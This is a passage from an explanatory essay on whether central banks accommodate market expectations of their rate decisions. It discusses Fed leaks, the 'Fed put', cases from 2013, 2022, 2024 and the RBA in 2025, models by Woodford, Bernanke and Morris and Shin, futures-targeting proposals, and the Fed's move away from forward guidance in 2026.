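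Officials use public speeches in this contest, but Vissing-Jorgensen argues that private briefings are more effective, because an official who speaks anonymously can reveal confidential forecasts or colleagues' views. Few officials have been caught, though Jeffrey Lacker resigned as president of the Richmond Fed in 2017 over a 2012 conversation with an analyst at a firm that sold policy intelligence to investors.

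Most of the evidence for private briefings is circumstantial. From 1994 to 2011, US share prices rose by about half a percent on average in the 24 hours before scheduled FOMC announcements, even though officials made no public comments then. Another study that Vissing-Jorgensen reviews used about 29,000 entries from Fed governors' calendars. In the second, fourth and sixth weeks after an FOMC meeting, shares did better on days when governors had calls or meetings with regional Fed presidents. In a later paper, *Informal Central Bank Communication* (2020), Vissing-Jorgensen argues from the timing of share returns that unattributed communication is central to how the Fed conveys its policy.

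Leaks aren't the only possible reason for these returns, but they make it harder to test for accommodation. An unexplained move in the odds might come from an official's private conversation. If the committee then does what the odds implied, a researcher could mistake a signal from the Fed for the influence of the market.

### How the Fed responds to falling share prices

Share prices move every day and officials talk about them often, so there is much more data on how they relate to policy. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) examines the common belief that the Fed cuts rates when share prices fall. (A put is an option that pays out when a price falls.) The paper studies the level of share prices rather than the odds of a rate decision, but cause and effect are similarly hard to separate, because bad economic news could lower both share prices and the policy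 rate.

They measured the returns on US shares, relative to short-term government debt, between consecutive FOMC meetings, leaving out the day of each meeting and the day before, when news about the decision might have moved prices. From 1994 to 2008, a 10% fall predicted a policy rate 32 basis points lower at the next meeting and 127 basis points lower after a year. Gains mostly did not predict rate changes, and neither did falls before 1994.

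To test whether the committee was responding to share prices, they read the minutes of 184 meetings from 1994 to 2016. They found 975 mentions of the stock market and classified each by whether it described a rise or a fall and why the market was said to matter. When a set of minutes had 2.6 more negative mentions than usual (one standard deviation), the policy rate fell by a cumulative 32 basis points. Positive mentions did not predict rate rises. Mentions by committee members also predicted cuts, so the result didn't come only from staff summaries of the news.

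In more than 70% of their mentions of share prices, committee members treated them as something that affects the economy, mainly because people spend less when their wealth falls. Members much less often treated share prices as a forecast of the economy. The paper illustrates the size of the effect on spending with figures from 2007, when US households owned $17.8 trillion of shares. If people cut their spending by four cents for each dollar they lose, a 10% fall in share prices lowers spending by $71 billion, or about half a percent of that year's GDP.

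The statistical results fit this account. When Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen added Fed staff forecasts of growth and inflation to their regression, the estimated effect of a fall in share prices shrank by 69% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the response therefore seems to be explained by the growth forecast, but falling share prices may have worsened the forecast, or the same bad news may have lowered both. To address this, they separated share price falls caused by investors becoming more wary of risk from those caused by news about growth, and found that both predicted rate cuts. Falls caused by wariness of risk are closer to the independent price moves that a good test needs, though the separation relies on assumptions about how shares and bonds move together.

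In the published 2021 version of their paper, Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen report little evidence that the Fed reacted to share prices beyond their effect on expected growth. This suggests the Fed behaves like the central bank in Caballero and Simsek's model, which responds to markets because they affect demand, not because they predict its decisions.

Some evidence in the paper counts against the view that the Fed strongly accommodates market expectations. After share prices fell, much of the Fed's easing came gradually and partly surprised investors. The paper also cites earlier work by Cieslak, which found that the Fed cut rates in downturns by more than the public expected. A committee whose main aim was to deliver what traders had priced in would not have surprised them in this way. However, these surprises built up over months, so the odds on the eve of each meeting could still have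 been accurate.

### September 2013: the taper that did not happen

In May and June 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, said that the Fed might start to slow its $85 billion of monthly bond purchases later in the year. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from about 2% in late May to nearly 3% in early September. No widely traded contract paid out on whether the Fed would slow its purchases, so there were no market odds like those for a rate change. The nearest equivalent is polls of economists, most of whom expected a first reduction on 18 September, typically of around $10 billion. The Fed made no reduction, and the ten-year yield fell by roughly 15 basis points that day.

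The economic data explain this decision better than signalling or accommodation, neither of which fits well. Job growth had slowed over the summer, Congress was close to shutting down the government, and the committee said it wanted more evidence of progress. The Fed had signalled a taper and investors had prepared for one, so a committee that wanted to avoid surprises had good reason to go ahead.

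The committee's statement also warned that tighter financial conditions could slow the recovery. Conditions had tightened largely because investors expected a taper and had pushed up long-term rates in advance. This produced some of the tightening that a taper would have caused, which gave the Fed a reason to wait. Expecting a taper may therefore have made it less likely. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the weak data might have been enough to delay the taper anyway. Accommodation of market expectations may also have had some influence but been outweighed, particularly as a few committee members later called the decision close.

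### Two newspaper reports before Fed meetings

People who argue that the Fed does what markets expect most often cite the rate rise of June 2022. In early May, Powell had said the Fed would raise rates by half a point in both June and July if the economic data came in as expected, which Fortune (2022) called "an unusually precise steer". On 10 June, five days before the decision, S&P Global's *Another steep rate hike coming at next week's Fed meeting* (2022) still reported Powell's position that the committee was not considering a three-quarter-point rise.

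That same day, new data put consumer price inflation at 8.6% over the year to May. A University of Michigan survey found that consumers expected prices to rise by 5.4% over the next year, the most since 1981, as Treasury & Risk (2022) reported. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2022), before the inflation figures came out, traders broadly expected half-point rises in June and July. Afterwards, they saw a considerable probability of a three-quarter-point rise at each meeting.

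Officials could not respond in public because the "blackout", the period before a meeting when they stop commenting on policy, had begun on 4 June. On Monday 13 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a rise of 75 basis points was now possible. FXStreet (2022), a trading news site, put the odds of a 50-basis-point rise at about 70% before the article and the odds of a 75-basis-point rise at about 94% after it. The exact figures vary with the time of day, but MNI (2022) also put the odds of a 75-basis-point rise above 90% before the decision. On Wednesday the committee raised rates by 75 basis points.

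The inflation data clearly started this shift. Powell told reporters that one factor in the decision was "what we saw in inflation expectations", meaning how fast people expected prices to rise, not what traders expected the Fed to do. But most traders had seen the same data by Friday, and on Monday morning they still expected a half-point rise. The article seems to explain much of the change after that, and what we can infer from it about the committee depends on where its information came from.

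If a senior official was behind the newspaper report, the Fed had decided on a larger rise, or was close to deciding, and was preparing traders for it. Mellon took this view. It guessed in its commentary that colleagues had complained to Powell over the weekend that firm guidance was limiting their choices, and that the solution was to "socialize" a larger rise through the newspaper. If that is right, the Fed wanted to avoid surprising traders, but did so by changing their expectations rather than by keeping to a half-point rise.

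The reporter may instead have worked out from the data that officials would have to reconsider. The 94% would then have come at least partly from an outsider's forecast, and an undecided committee would have met knowing that a half-point rise would come as a shock. Schneider, reporting for Reuters on the Monday, cited both the data and "fast-changing views in financial markets" as reasons the larger rise had become possible. Esther George, president of the Kansas City Fed, voted for a half point, so not everyone thought that the data or the odds required the larger rise. The transcript, due in early 2028, should show what members had decided before the article appeared.

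In June 2022, the committee seems to have signaled a decision in response to the data and then followed through. This is weak evidence that it accommodated market expectations, because it abandoned the plan it had spent six weeks telling traders to expect.

September 2024 followed a similar course, but traders ended up much less certain. After inflation data on 11 September, futures implied roughly a 15% chance that the Fed would start cutting rates with a half point instead of a quarter. The next day, during the blackout, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* described the choice as close. William Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, also argued publicly for the larger cut. By 17 September the odds of a half point had risen to around 60%, although very little economic news had come out in the meantime. The committee cut by a half point on the 18th.

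The change in the odds made a quarter-point cut a bigger surprise than a half-point cut. With a 15% chance of a half-point cut, traders expected a cut of about 29 basis points on average, so a half point would have surprised them by 21 basis points and a quarter point by only 4. With a 60% chance, they expected 40, so a half point would have surprised them by 10 and a quarter point by 15. A committee that mildly disliked surprises would have had a clear reason to choose a quarter point before the odds changed and a slight reason to choose a half point afterward.

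That slight reason could have tipped an almost evenly balanced committee, but it can't explain much more. Powell justified the larger cut by saying that the labour market had been cooling and that the committee might well have cut in July if it had already seen the employment report published two days after that meeting. But most economists had the same data and forecast a quarter-point cut, and one Fed governor, Michelle Bowman, voted for one, so the data alone did not settle the decision. The articles may have conveyed what Powell wanted, or they may have persuaded traders that a half-point cut was possible and so made it easier for the committee to choose one. The odds rose just when the Fed might have been signalling, so outsiders can't tell these two possibilities apart.

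### Australia, July 2025: traders were confident and wrong

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) provided a cleaner test on 8 July 2025, because its officials had not tried to steer traders before the meeting. Swaps implied a 92% probability of a quarter-point cut, according to MNI (2025), but the RBA's board left its policy rate, the cash rate, at 3.85%.

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025), board members noted that traders had almost fully priced in a cut. They also recalled earlier occasions when traders had been very confident and the bank had done something else. All of them thought that rates should fall further over time, but a majority wanted to wait. Some inflation figures had been slightly higher than the staff expected, the labour market was still tight, and a third cut in four meetings would have been less cautious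 than the board had planned. More complete inflation data would arrive before the August meeting. A minority wanted to cut immediately because they were more worried about weak growth in Australia and abroad.

Nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone treated market pricing as a reason to cut, though minutes are edited summaries and therefore weaker evidence than a transcript. According to the minutes, expectations of further cuts had already eased financial conditions, which made waiting less harmful. Investors' expectations may similarly have reduced the need for the Fed to act in 2013.

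In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Media Conference Monetary Policy Decision*, reporters asked why nobody had warned the market. The governor, Michele Bullock, replied that it would have been inappropriate to hint at a decision the board's nine members had not yet made. A Bloomberg reporter recalled that in earlier years someone at the bank would have leaked a correction when traders were "looking the wrong way". Bullock agreed that this could no longer happen.

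The traders' confidence therefore came largely from their own reading of data that the board also had but interpreted differently. The monthly figures for May showed annual inflation of 2.1%, close to the bottom of the RBA's target range of 2% to 3%. Bullock considered those figures volatile and distorted by energy subsidies, and preferred the quarterly measure of underlying inflation, which was at 2.9%. At the Fed, a well-sourced newspaper article might have corrected the odds before the meeting, and the market would have been credited with another accurate forecast.

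At least one well-informed observer had predicted that the RBA would do what markets expected. Luci Ellis, the chief economist of Westpac and a former assistant governor of the RBA, changed her forecast in late June from an August cut to a July one. Westpac (2025) reported that Ellis expected the RBA to "validate market pricing" because it was planning to cut soon anyway, though she warned that a cut was less certain than traders thought. Her argument was sensible, because if the RBA was going to cut within weeks, cutting early would do little harm and would spare investors a surprise.

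After the meeting, Ellis suggested that the high odds might have made a cut less attractive. Martin's *RBA holds steady as psychology and politics drive delay* quotes Ellis as saying that a July cut "could have looked like the market pricing forced the cut". The board could demonstrate its independence by waiting five weeks, with essentially no effect on inflation. No board member has confirmed this motive, and the board's stated reasons are enough to explain the decision. But if Ellis is right, a bank that cares about its reputation may sometimes have a reason to do the opposite of what traders expect.

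In Bonomi and Uppal's formula, α is the weight a central bank gives to what investors have prepared for. The board's decision to hold puts a rough upper limit on α. A 92% chance of a quarter-point cut means that investors had prepared for a cut of 23 basis points on average. If the bank can choose only between holding and cutting by 25 basis points, it cuts when the formula gives a preferred cut above 12.5. Suppose the majority thought the economy needed a cut of 10 basis points. The board would then have cut if α had been above 0.19. If the majority thought no cut was needed yet, α could have been as high as 0.54. The board therefore did not simply deliver what traders had priced in, but it may have given their expectations some weight.

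According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's August *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025), the market expected a quarter-point cut at that meeting. By then the quarterly data had shown underlying inflation still falling, as the majority had hoped, and the board cut the rate to 3.6%. The same board had gone against market expectations five weeks earlier, so the August cut does not by itself show that it was accommodating the market.

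## Can a central bank learn from a market that is predicting the central bank?

Even a central bank that doesn't mind surprising traders has a reason to watch market prices, because traders may know things about the economy that its staff have missed. Bernanke (2004), then a Federal Reserve governor, noted in *What policymakers can learn from asset prices* that long-term US interest rates had fallen below short-term ones two to six quarters before every recession since 1964, with only one false alarm. He thought the Fed should check traders' predictions of the policy rate for a different reason, to see whether it had made itself understood, but that trying to meet them "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors".

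The economist Paul Samuelson had used a similar image ten years earlier, at a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. His *Panel Discussion* (1994) compares Alan Greenspan, who spoke of acting in accord with the bond market, to a monkey seeing a mirror for the first time. The monkey takes its reflection for another monkey and thinks the reactions it sees are new information. Samuelson argued that most bond traders had no independent view of inflation and worried mainly about what the Fed would do, so bond prices reflected what traders had heard Greenspan say. As evidence, he recalled that traders used to sell bonds whenever the weekly money supply figures came in high, because they thought the Fed believed that money growth drives inflation, even though they didn't believe it themselves.

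Samuelson was probably too hard on bond traders, but a central bank can have trouble learning from them even if they know a great deal. The circularity problem arises when policy responds to a forecast that itself predicts policy. The forecast may then lose its information, or any of several different forecasts could come true.

### Why a forecast that never moves is no guide

The simplest case comes from Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*. Suppose that a central bank wants inflation of 2%. Traders can see a coming shock, s, such as a jump in import costs. The bank can't see the shock and knows only the traders' forecast of inflation, f. Its policy lowers inflation by an amount u, so

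inflation = 2 + s − u + noise

For each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, the bank takes λ (lambda) points off inflation, so u = λ(f − 2). Traders know this rule and allow for it, which makes their forecast

f = 2 + s / (1 + λ)

Suppose the shock is one percentage point. If the bank ignores the forecast, traders predict 3%, and the forecast shows the size of the shock exactly. The bank then decides to take one point off inflation for each point of excess (λ = 1). Traders expect this and predict 2.5%, so the bank takes off only half a point and inflation comes in at 2.5%. Once the bank realizes that a forecast of 2.5% now signals a shock of a full point, it doubles λ to 2. The forecast drops to 2.33%, and the bank then needs a λ of 3. The bank's best λ is always one more than the λ traders have allowed for, so it never settles.

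The bank also cannot always steer the forecast to 2%. If it did, the forecast would be 2% whether the shock was large, small or negative, and the bank, seeing the same number each time, would have to respond in the same way. Inflation would then rise and fall with the shock, and the 2% forecast would be wrong.

The bank could get close to its goal by choosing a very large λ. With a λ of 99, a one-point shock would raise inflation by only 0.01 points. But a forecasting error of 0.1 points would then move inflation by almost ten points. Woodford objects that such a rule gives the forecaster "extreme power over the economy" and relies on the forecaster having no reason to use it.

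Real prices contain errors of this kind. Bernanke cited estimates that investors' demand for protection against inflation added between 0.35 and 1 percentage points to one market measure of expected inflation, and the amount changed over time. Woodford's example would include some noise if a pension fund's hedging shifted the market forecast at the last minute, after informed traders had worked out their own forecasts. We assume that the shocks have a standard deviation of one point and the hedging errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

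The adjustment between the bank and traders now settles at a λ of 4. Ignoring the noise that nobody can forecast, inflation typically misses its target by 0.45 points, compared with one point if the bank ignored the market. The bank could reduce the miss to 0.38 by committing to a λ of about 2.4. But once traders believed the promise, the forecast would move more with each shock, and the bank would then do better by responding more strongly than it had promised. If the hedging errors were five times as large, λ would settle at 1 and the typical miss would be 0.71. The hedging errors therefore give the example a solution, but they also mean the bank learns much less from the market than traders know.

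In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) extended the argument to an economy that changes over time, where firms adjust their prices slowly and shocks hit both demand and supply. They showed that if the central bank strictly targets private forecasts of inflation, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, a situation in which people make the best forecasts they can from what they know, including the bank's rule. They also showed that policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. They concluded that a central bank needs an explicit structural model of what causes inflation and how policy affects it, and that private forecasts may contain useful information but can't replace this model.

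Past data won't necessarily show the bank how much to rely on a forecast. In Woodford's example, the forecast predicts inflation very well before the bank starts using it, but the relationship changes once the bank acts on the forecast. Past data can also make a useful indicator look useless. If the bank could see the shock and offset it exactly, a researcher would find no connection between the shock and later inflation, and might advise the bank to stop watching the shock, even though the bank's response to it was keeping inflation steady.

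### When any forecast could come true

A strong response to market prices can also let groundless expectations come true. Suppose a central bank raises its policy rate whenever long-term interest rates rise. Long-term rates depend on the policy rates investors expect in the future. If investors start to expect a higher policy rate for no good reason, long-term rates rise, the bank raises its policy rate, and investors turn out to be right.

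Woodford works through a similar case. A central bank wants to offset changes in the demand for money, but can't observe them. When people want to hold more money than usual, the short-term interest rate rises above the rate for a term twice as long, so the bank creates money whenever this gap widens. But the gap also widens if people expect a burst of inflation that will later fade. The bank mistakes the wider gap for extra demand, creates more money, and so causes the inflation that people expected.

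A moderate response avoids this problem. Groundless inflation becomes possible once the response is stronger than a threshold, which depends on how strongly people cut their money holdings when interest rates rise. In Woodford's main illustration the threshold is 4, and the response is 10. Below the threshold, the model has only one stable outcome, in which the bank reduces the swings in output and prices but never eliminates them. The model has many stable outcomes above the threshold, and the swings can be of any size. Bernanke and Woodford found that economies where policy responds to forecasts in a more general way are also particularly prone to multiple equilibria.

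If the bank in Woodford's model responded to output instead of interest rates, it could respond as strongly as it liked without letting groundless expectations come true. Output departs from normal because of the shock itself, while the gap between interest rates also reflects what people think will happen next. Woodford concludes that a bank should prefer indicators of the causes of inflation to indicators of expected inflation, even when both have predicted inflation equally well.

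In the extreme case, a rate-setting committee always does what traders have priced in. It raises rates by 25 basis points if they expect 25, and by 50 if they expect 50. Any price would then be correct, so the market would forecast perfectly, but its prices would contain no information about which rate the economy needed.

A committee that accommodates traders only partly is in a better position to learn from them. If α, the weight on market expectations in Bonomi and Uppal's formula, is below 1 and the bank can choose any rate, the only self-consistent expectation is the traders' best estimate of what the economy needs. In the earlier example, either of two rises could come true because the bank moved in steps of 25 basis points.

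Even partial accommodation of market expectations reduces the reward for researching the economy. Suppose futures have priced in a rise of 25 basis points and a small trader discovers that the economy needs 50. If the bank ignores market expectations, it raises rates by 50 and the trader gains 25 basis points. If it gives those expectations a weight, α, of 0.4, it raises rates by 40 and the trader gains 15. With an α of 0.9, the gain is only 2.5, which may not cover the cost of the research, in which case traders will do better to study the committee than the economy.

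In 2015, Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein published a general analysis of the problem for governments that intervene in response to market prices. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) summarizes one of its cases, in which market prices become less informative about a financial firm when a government uses them to decide whether to rescue it. A trader who discovers that the firm is failing gains less from selling its shares if the fall in price will trigger a rescue. Rate decisions reduce the value of research in a similar way, but a rescue works against the trader's bet, while an accommodating central bank moves rates less than the trader's research would justify.

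### How guidance makes prices less informative

Traders also learn about policy from the central bank's own statements, which may crowd out what traders know themselves. In *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, Morris and Shin (2005) discuss Bernanke's claims that clear communication would help markets price assets more efficiently and bring traders' expectations of interest rates closer to the bank's. They accept the second claim but argue that it makes the first doubtful, because prices contain less of traders' own views if traders adopt the bank's. Kevin Warsh, a longstanding critic of forward guidance, makes a related argument for letting prices reflect traders' own views.

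They cite research on the weekly money supply figures that Samuelson mentioned. In October 1979 the Fed began to emphasize money growth more. From 1977 until then, the yield on three-month government debt had changed little in the hour and a half around each announcement. Over the next three years the variance of those changes was more than thirty times as large. The most likely reason is that traders thought the Fed would act on the figures, since the figures had not become thirty times more useful as a guide to the economy. The increase overstates this effect, though, because the Fed's new approach made short-term interest rates more volatile in general.

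Morris and Shin give another example from the labour market. The US government publishes two estimates of employment each month, one from a survey of households and one from employers' payrolls. Research they cite found that the two were about equally good guides to the labour market, but bond traders reacted far more to the payroll figures, which the Fed was known to prefer. A trader who thought the household survey was right could still lose money by betting on it.

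They model this difficulty in their 2018 paper and call it the "reflection problem", after Samuelson's monkey. The central bank wants to set a rate that suits the economy. Each trader has some private information about the economy, and all have heard the same "fashionable market narrative", which may be wrong. The bank also has its own information. It sets the rate at a weighted average of the market's view and its own estimate, and traders try to guess that rate.

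When many traders' views are averaged, errors in their private information largely cancel out, but an error in a narrative they all share does not. The market's view is therefore most useful when traders rely on their private information. But because the bank follows the market, a trader who wants to predict the bank's decision has to guess what other traders think. The shared narrative is a better guide to that than private information, since everyone has heard it. The more weight the bank gives the market, the more traders rely on the narrative.

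The table shows Morris and Shin's numerical example, in which traders care only about matching the bank and each trader's private information is twice as precise as the narrative or the bank's own estimate. The last column gives the bank's expected squared error, calculated from their formula and scaled so that the error from ignoring the market is 1.

| Bank's weight on the market | Traders' weight on private information | Bank's expected squared error |
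|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The best weight for a bank to commit to putting on the market is 0.63. A bank that can't commit ends up at 0.71, because it takes the market's accuracy on the day as given and ignores how its own habits affect that accuracy. Apart from ignoring the market, the worst result in the table comes from studying prices before starting to use them. A bank that did this would find that traders gave two-thirds weight to private information, and would conclude that it should put a weight of 0.9 on the market. It would expect an error of 0.10, but the actual error would be 0.57. Above 0.9 the error continues to rise, and at exactly 1 traders would only be guessing one another's guesses, so any price could be correct.

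These results depend on the assumption that the bank cannot observe the narrative. If it could, it could subtract the narrative's influence from the market's view and recover almost everything traders know. Morris and Shin acknowledge this but do not consider it relevant to actual policy. The assumption seems too strong, since central bank staff read the same newspapers and analysts' notes as traders. A bank that can identify part of the narrative should be able to correct for that part, so the loss of information is probably smaller than the figures in the table.

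Giving traders better public information can also either help or hurt the bank. Suppose the bank keeps its weight on the market at 0.63 and makes a vague shared narrative three times as precise, from an eighth of the precision of private information to three-eighths. The part of the bank's error that comes from the market rises from 0.10 to 0.13, because traders rely more on a narrative that is still imprecise. If the narrative becomes twice as precise as private information, this part drops to 0.07. So vague guidance can make a central bank's decisions worse, while very precise guidance would improve them.

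*Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared forward guidance across countries and found that it generally reduced the response of government bond yields to economic news. This is only weak evidence that prices had become less informative, because yields should respond less to news if a central bank has made a believable promise about its rate. But guidance that named a date in the near future made yields respond more to news. Ehrmann and colleagues explain this with a model in which traders also learn from market prices. In this model, more precise public information about future rates makes those prices less informative, which can leave traders more uncertain than before.

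Inflation swaps may provide a practical example. One party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be, so the fixed rate is a common measure of expected inflation. Morris and Shin note that, especially after 2014, this rate began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields. Perhaps central banks had let traders know that a fall in the swap rate would lead to easier policy, so traders bought bonds whenever it fell, which pushed down yields. But low bond yields may also have made the fixed payments from swaps more attractive to investors, which would make the two rates move together even if central banks ignored them.

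### Asking traders a different question

Woolsey (2011) writes in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* that Bernanke and Woodford think it desirable for a central bank to keep private inflation forecasts on target, provided that it doesn't do so by simply responding to those forecasts. They also suggest that a bank could use private forecasts of the *shocks* to inflation and output in its own model. In the example with a 2% target, traders would report s instead of f. Their reports would still be useful if the bank offset the shock completely, because offsetting the shock wouldn't change its size.

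Asking what inflation would be if the bank did nothing solves the problem of the forecast that never moves, but it is hard to turn into a market. A bet has to pay out on something measurable, and nobody can measure what inflation would have been if the bank had done nothing. The bank could survey forecasters instead, but it could not easily check or reward their answers.

Woolsey, an economist who wants central banks to target nominal GDP (total spending in the economy), instead objects to Bernanke and Woodford's assumption that all private forecasters have the true model of the economy and the right information. If they did, Woolsey points out, the bank could just hire one of them. In reality forecasters disagree and none has the true model, so a bank should combine its own forecast with theirs. This is a good reason to use private forecasts alongside a model, but it doesn't justify responding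 to forecasts alone, because private forecasts still allow for what the bank will do, even when several are combined.

*Velocity Futures Markets*, a 2006 paper by Aaron Jackson and Scott Sumner, proposes that traders bet on next period's value of the bank's goal divided by the current setting of its policy instrument. Suppose the goal is nominal GDP of $30 trillion and the instrument is the money supply. If traders expect a ratio of 5, the bank should supply $6 trillion. If they then foresee a slump and lower their estimate to 4.8, it should supply $6.25 trillion. The contract's price would reflect the worse outlook even though a forecast of nominal GDP would stay at $30 trillion, because the larger money supply offsets the slump.

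Jackson and Sumner argue that this weakens the case for a structural model. It does so only if the ratio stays roughly the same when the bank changes the money supply. When interest rates are close to zero, people may hold the extra money, and the ratio then falls as fast as the money supply grows. The contract would then show that a problem existed but not how much money would solve it.

Sumner also argues, in the blog post *Against models*, that policymakers should subsidize futures markets that forecast their goals conditional on different policy settings. One contract might forecast inflation if the bank raises rates by 25 basis points, and another if it raises them by 50. All bets on the option the bank rejects would be cancelled. The bank would choose the option with the forecast closest to its target. The forecasts would remain useful even if the bank hit its target, because those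 for the rejected options would still differ from the one for the chosen option.

Such forecasts can mislead if the bank knows something that traders don't. Suppose traders believe that the bank would raise rates by 50 basis points only if its staff had seen alarming inflation figures. They might then forecast inflation of 2.6% after a rise of 50 basis points and 2.2% after a rise of 25. If the bank treated the difference between these forecasts as the effect of its decision, it would wrongly conclude that raising rates by more causes higher inflation. To avoid this mistake, it would have to publish its information before the market closed, or choose in a way that did not depend on that information.

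### Letting trades set policy

Other proposals would take the decision away from the committee. Bernanke and Woodford cite Kevin Dowd (1994) and Sumner (1995), who proposed that a central bank fix the price of a futures contract on consumer prices. Sumner later favoured a contract on nominal GDP.

Suppose a central bank with a 2% inflation target offers to buy or sell a contract that pays the buyer $1,000 for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds 2%, and costs the buyer $1,000 for each point by which it falls short. Traders who expect 3% inflation buy the contract. For each contract it sells, the bank automatically withdraws a set amount of money from the economy, which lowers expected inflation. Buying stops when traders expect 2%. If they expect less than 2%, they sell contracts to the bank, and it adds money to the economy.

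James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, found this hard to follow. In Cato Unbound's *There Are Limits to What Monetary Policy Can Accomplish* (2009), he wrote that a futures market normally determines a price, while Sumner seemed to be thinking of the quantity that people trade. The scheme avoids Bernanke and Woodford's result because it relies on that quantity. The price never moves and so contains no information, but the number of contracts shows how much tightening traders think the economy needs. Woolsey notes that in Bernanke and Woodford's main scenario the bank responds to a consensus of forecasters, even though their paper cites Dowd and Sumner. The proof that no equilibrium exists assumes the bank has only a forecast to go on, so it doesn't directly apply to a bank that responds to trades.

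Fixing the price also discourages groundless expectations. If traders expected 3% inflation for no reason, they would buy contracts, and their purchases would tighten policy. The bank in Woodford's example with two interest rates instead created money when people expected inflation.

But the problem returns because speculators have no reason to trade. A reader commenting on *Noah Smith criticizes NGDP futures targeting*, a 2013 post on Sumner's blog, pointed out that if speculators expect the system to work perfectly, they expect the contracts never to pay anything. If someone foresaw a shock and bought at 2%, the bank would tighten, inflation would be 2%, and the buyer would have gained nothing from the research. If nobody trades as a result, the bank doesn't tighten and the shock raises inflation.

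This resembles Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's paradox that traders have no reason to gather information if prices already reveal it. Woodford argues that the paradox is less troubling in practice, because prices don't reveal everything and people with better information do make money. A futures-targeting scheme could survive in the same way, but inflation would have to miss its target slightly, by enough to pay traders for their research, or the bank would have to subsidize trading, as Sumner suggests.

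No country has let one of these schemes set its monetary policy. The closest trial was a small prediction market on US nominal GDP, which the forecasting company Hypermind ran with the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. According to the Mercatus Center (2018), the market's forecast had reached nearly 4.8% by January 2018, and official figures a few months later showed growth of 4.8%. That is encouraging, but one accurate forecast is weak evidence, and the Fed was not using the market to set policy, so the trial could not show whether the forecasts would have remained useful if it had. Some of the successful traders also said they relied on estimates of current GDP growth from the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta, so a Fed that learned from this market would partly have been learning from its own staff's estimates.

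In all of these schemes, traders are asked about inflation, spending or the shocks that affect them, and none makes the odds of a rate decision a better guide to what the decision should be. Those odds are a forecast of what the committee will do, and larger bets would not change that. A committee can learn from them only if it has its own view of the economy to compare them with. The Reserve Bank of Australia's board could discount the 92% odds of a cut in July 2025 because it had its own reading of the inflation data. Without that reading, the board would not have known whether the odds contained news about the economy or only a guess about its decision.

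## What happens when a central bank stops guiding markets?

Until 1994, the Fed did not announce its rate decisions. Traders inferred them from how much government debt the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought or sold each day. On 4 February 1994 the FOMC raised its policy rate from 3% to 3.25%, the first rise in five years, and for the first time it published a statement on the same day. The statement was a few sentences long and did not give the new rate.

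Alan Greenspan had told Congress a few days earlier that rates would have to rise at some point, but the timing still surprised many investors. US share prices fell by more than 2% that day. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from a little under 6% to about 8% by November, as the Fed kept raising rates. According to the transcript of the February meeting, some members wanted a half-point rise, but Greenspan argued for a quarter point because he thought a larger move could badly damage the markets.

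Over the next 25 years the Fed told investors more and more. By 2000 it was publishing a statement after every meeting. In August 2003 it said it expected to keep rates low for "a considerable period". In 2004 it said rates would probably rise at a "measured" pace, then raised them by a quarter point at 17 meetings in a row. According to *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), forward guidance became a regular feature of the statements in December 2008. The Fed had just cut the policy rate almost to zero and had no room to cut further, but it could still lower long-term rates by persuading investors that the policy rate would stay low.

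In 2012 the Fed added the "dot plot", a chart showing where each official thinks the policy rate should be at the end of each of the next few years. According to CME Group, the Fed has released its projections with the policy statement since March 2013, and the chair has held a press conference after every meeting since 2019.

Kevin Warsh helped introduce regular guidance as a Fed governor during the 2008 financial crisis. He returned as chair in May 2026 and started to remove it. The months since then are an imperfect test of guidance's effects, because a war in the Middle East was also pushing up oil prices and investors were still getting to know a new chair.

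### June: the Fed drops its guidance

On 17 June 2026 the committee kept the policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75%. Its statement, only 130 words long, contained no forward guidance, The National's *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations* (2026) reported. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), some members had agreed to drop guidance because it did not suit the moment, while others objected to it in general.

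Warsh has two main objections to guidance. The first is that it limits the committee's freedom to act. In September 2020 the Fed said it would keep its policy rate near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation was on track to exceed 2% for some time. US consumer price inflation passed 5% in the middle of 2021, but the rate stayed near zero until March 2022. Warsh cites the economists Christina and David Romer, who concluded from this experience that guidance can prevent a quick reaction. The Fed also delayed because most officials thought the inflation would soon fade.

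His second objection is the hall-of-mirrors problem that Bernanke described in 2004. If the Fed has promised to hold rates and short-term interest rates barely move after an alarming inflation report, it can't tell whether traders think the report is a fluke or believe the promise. Warsh told reporters that market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and that when markets only reflect the Fed's own words, "we're being blind to it".

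At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole that August, Warsh listed the signals he wanted to see without this distortion, including the prices and trading volumes of government bonds, the value of the dollar, the cost of credit and commodity prices. He also cited a 2026 paper in which Fed economist Eric Engstrom found that investors are too slow to abandon the Fed's earlier projections when circumstances change, so their forecasts are wrong in predictable ways.

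But some guidance survived in June. Warsh submitted no projections, but the other 18 officials did, and half of them thought the policy rate should be higher by the end of the year. When a reporter said markets had taken these projections, known as dots, as guidance, Warsh replied that his colleagues had filled them in using pencils with big erasers. The dots and officials' speeches became the main clues to the next decision. Rugaber (2026), in *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*, suggested that Warsh's silence might give other policymakers more power.

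### July: a decision to wait pushes up long-term yields

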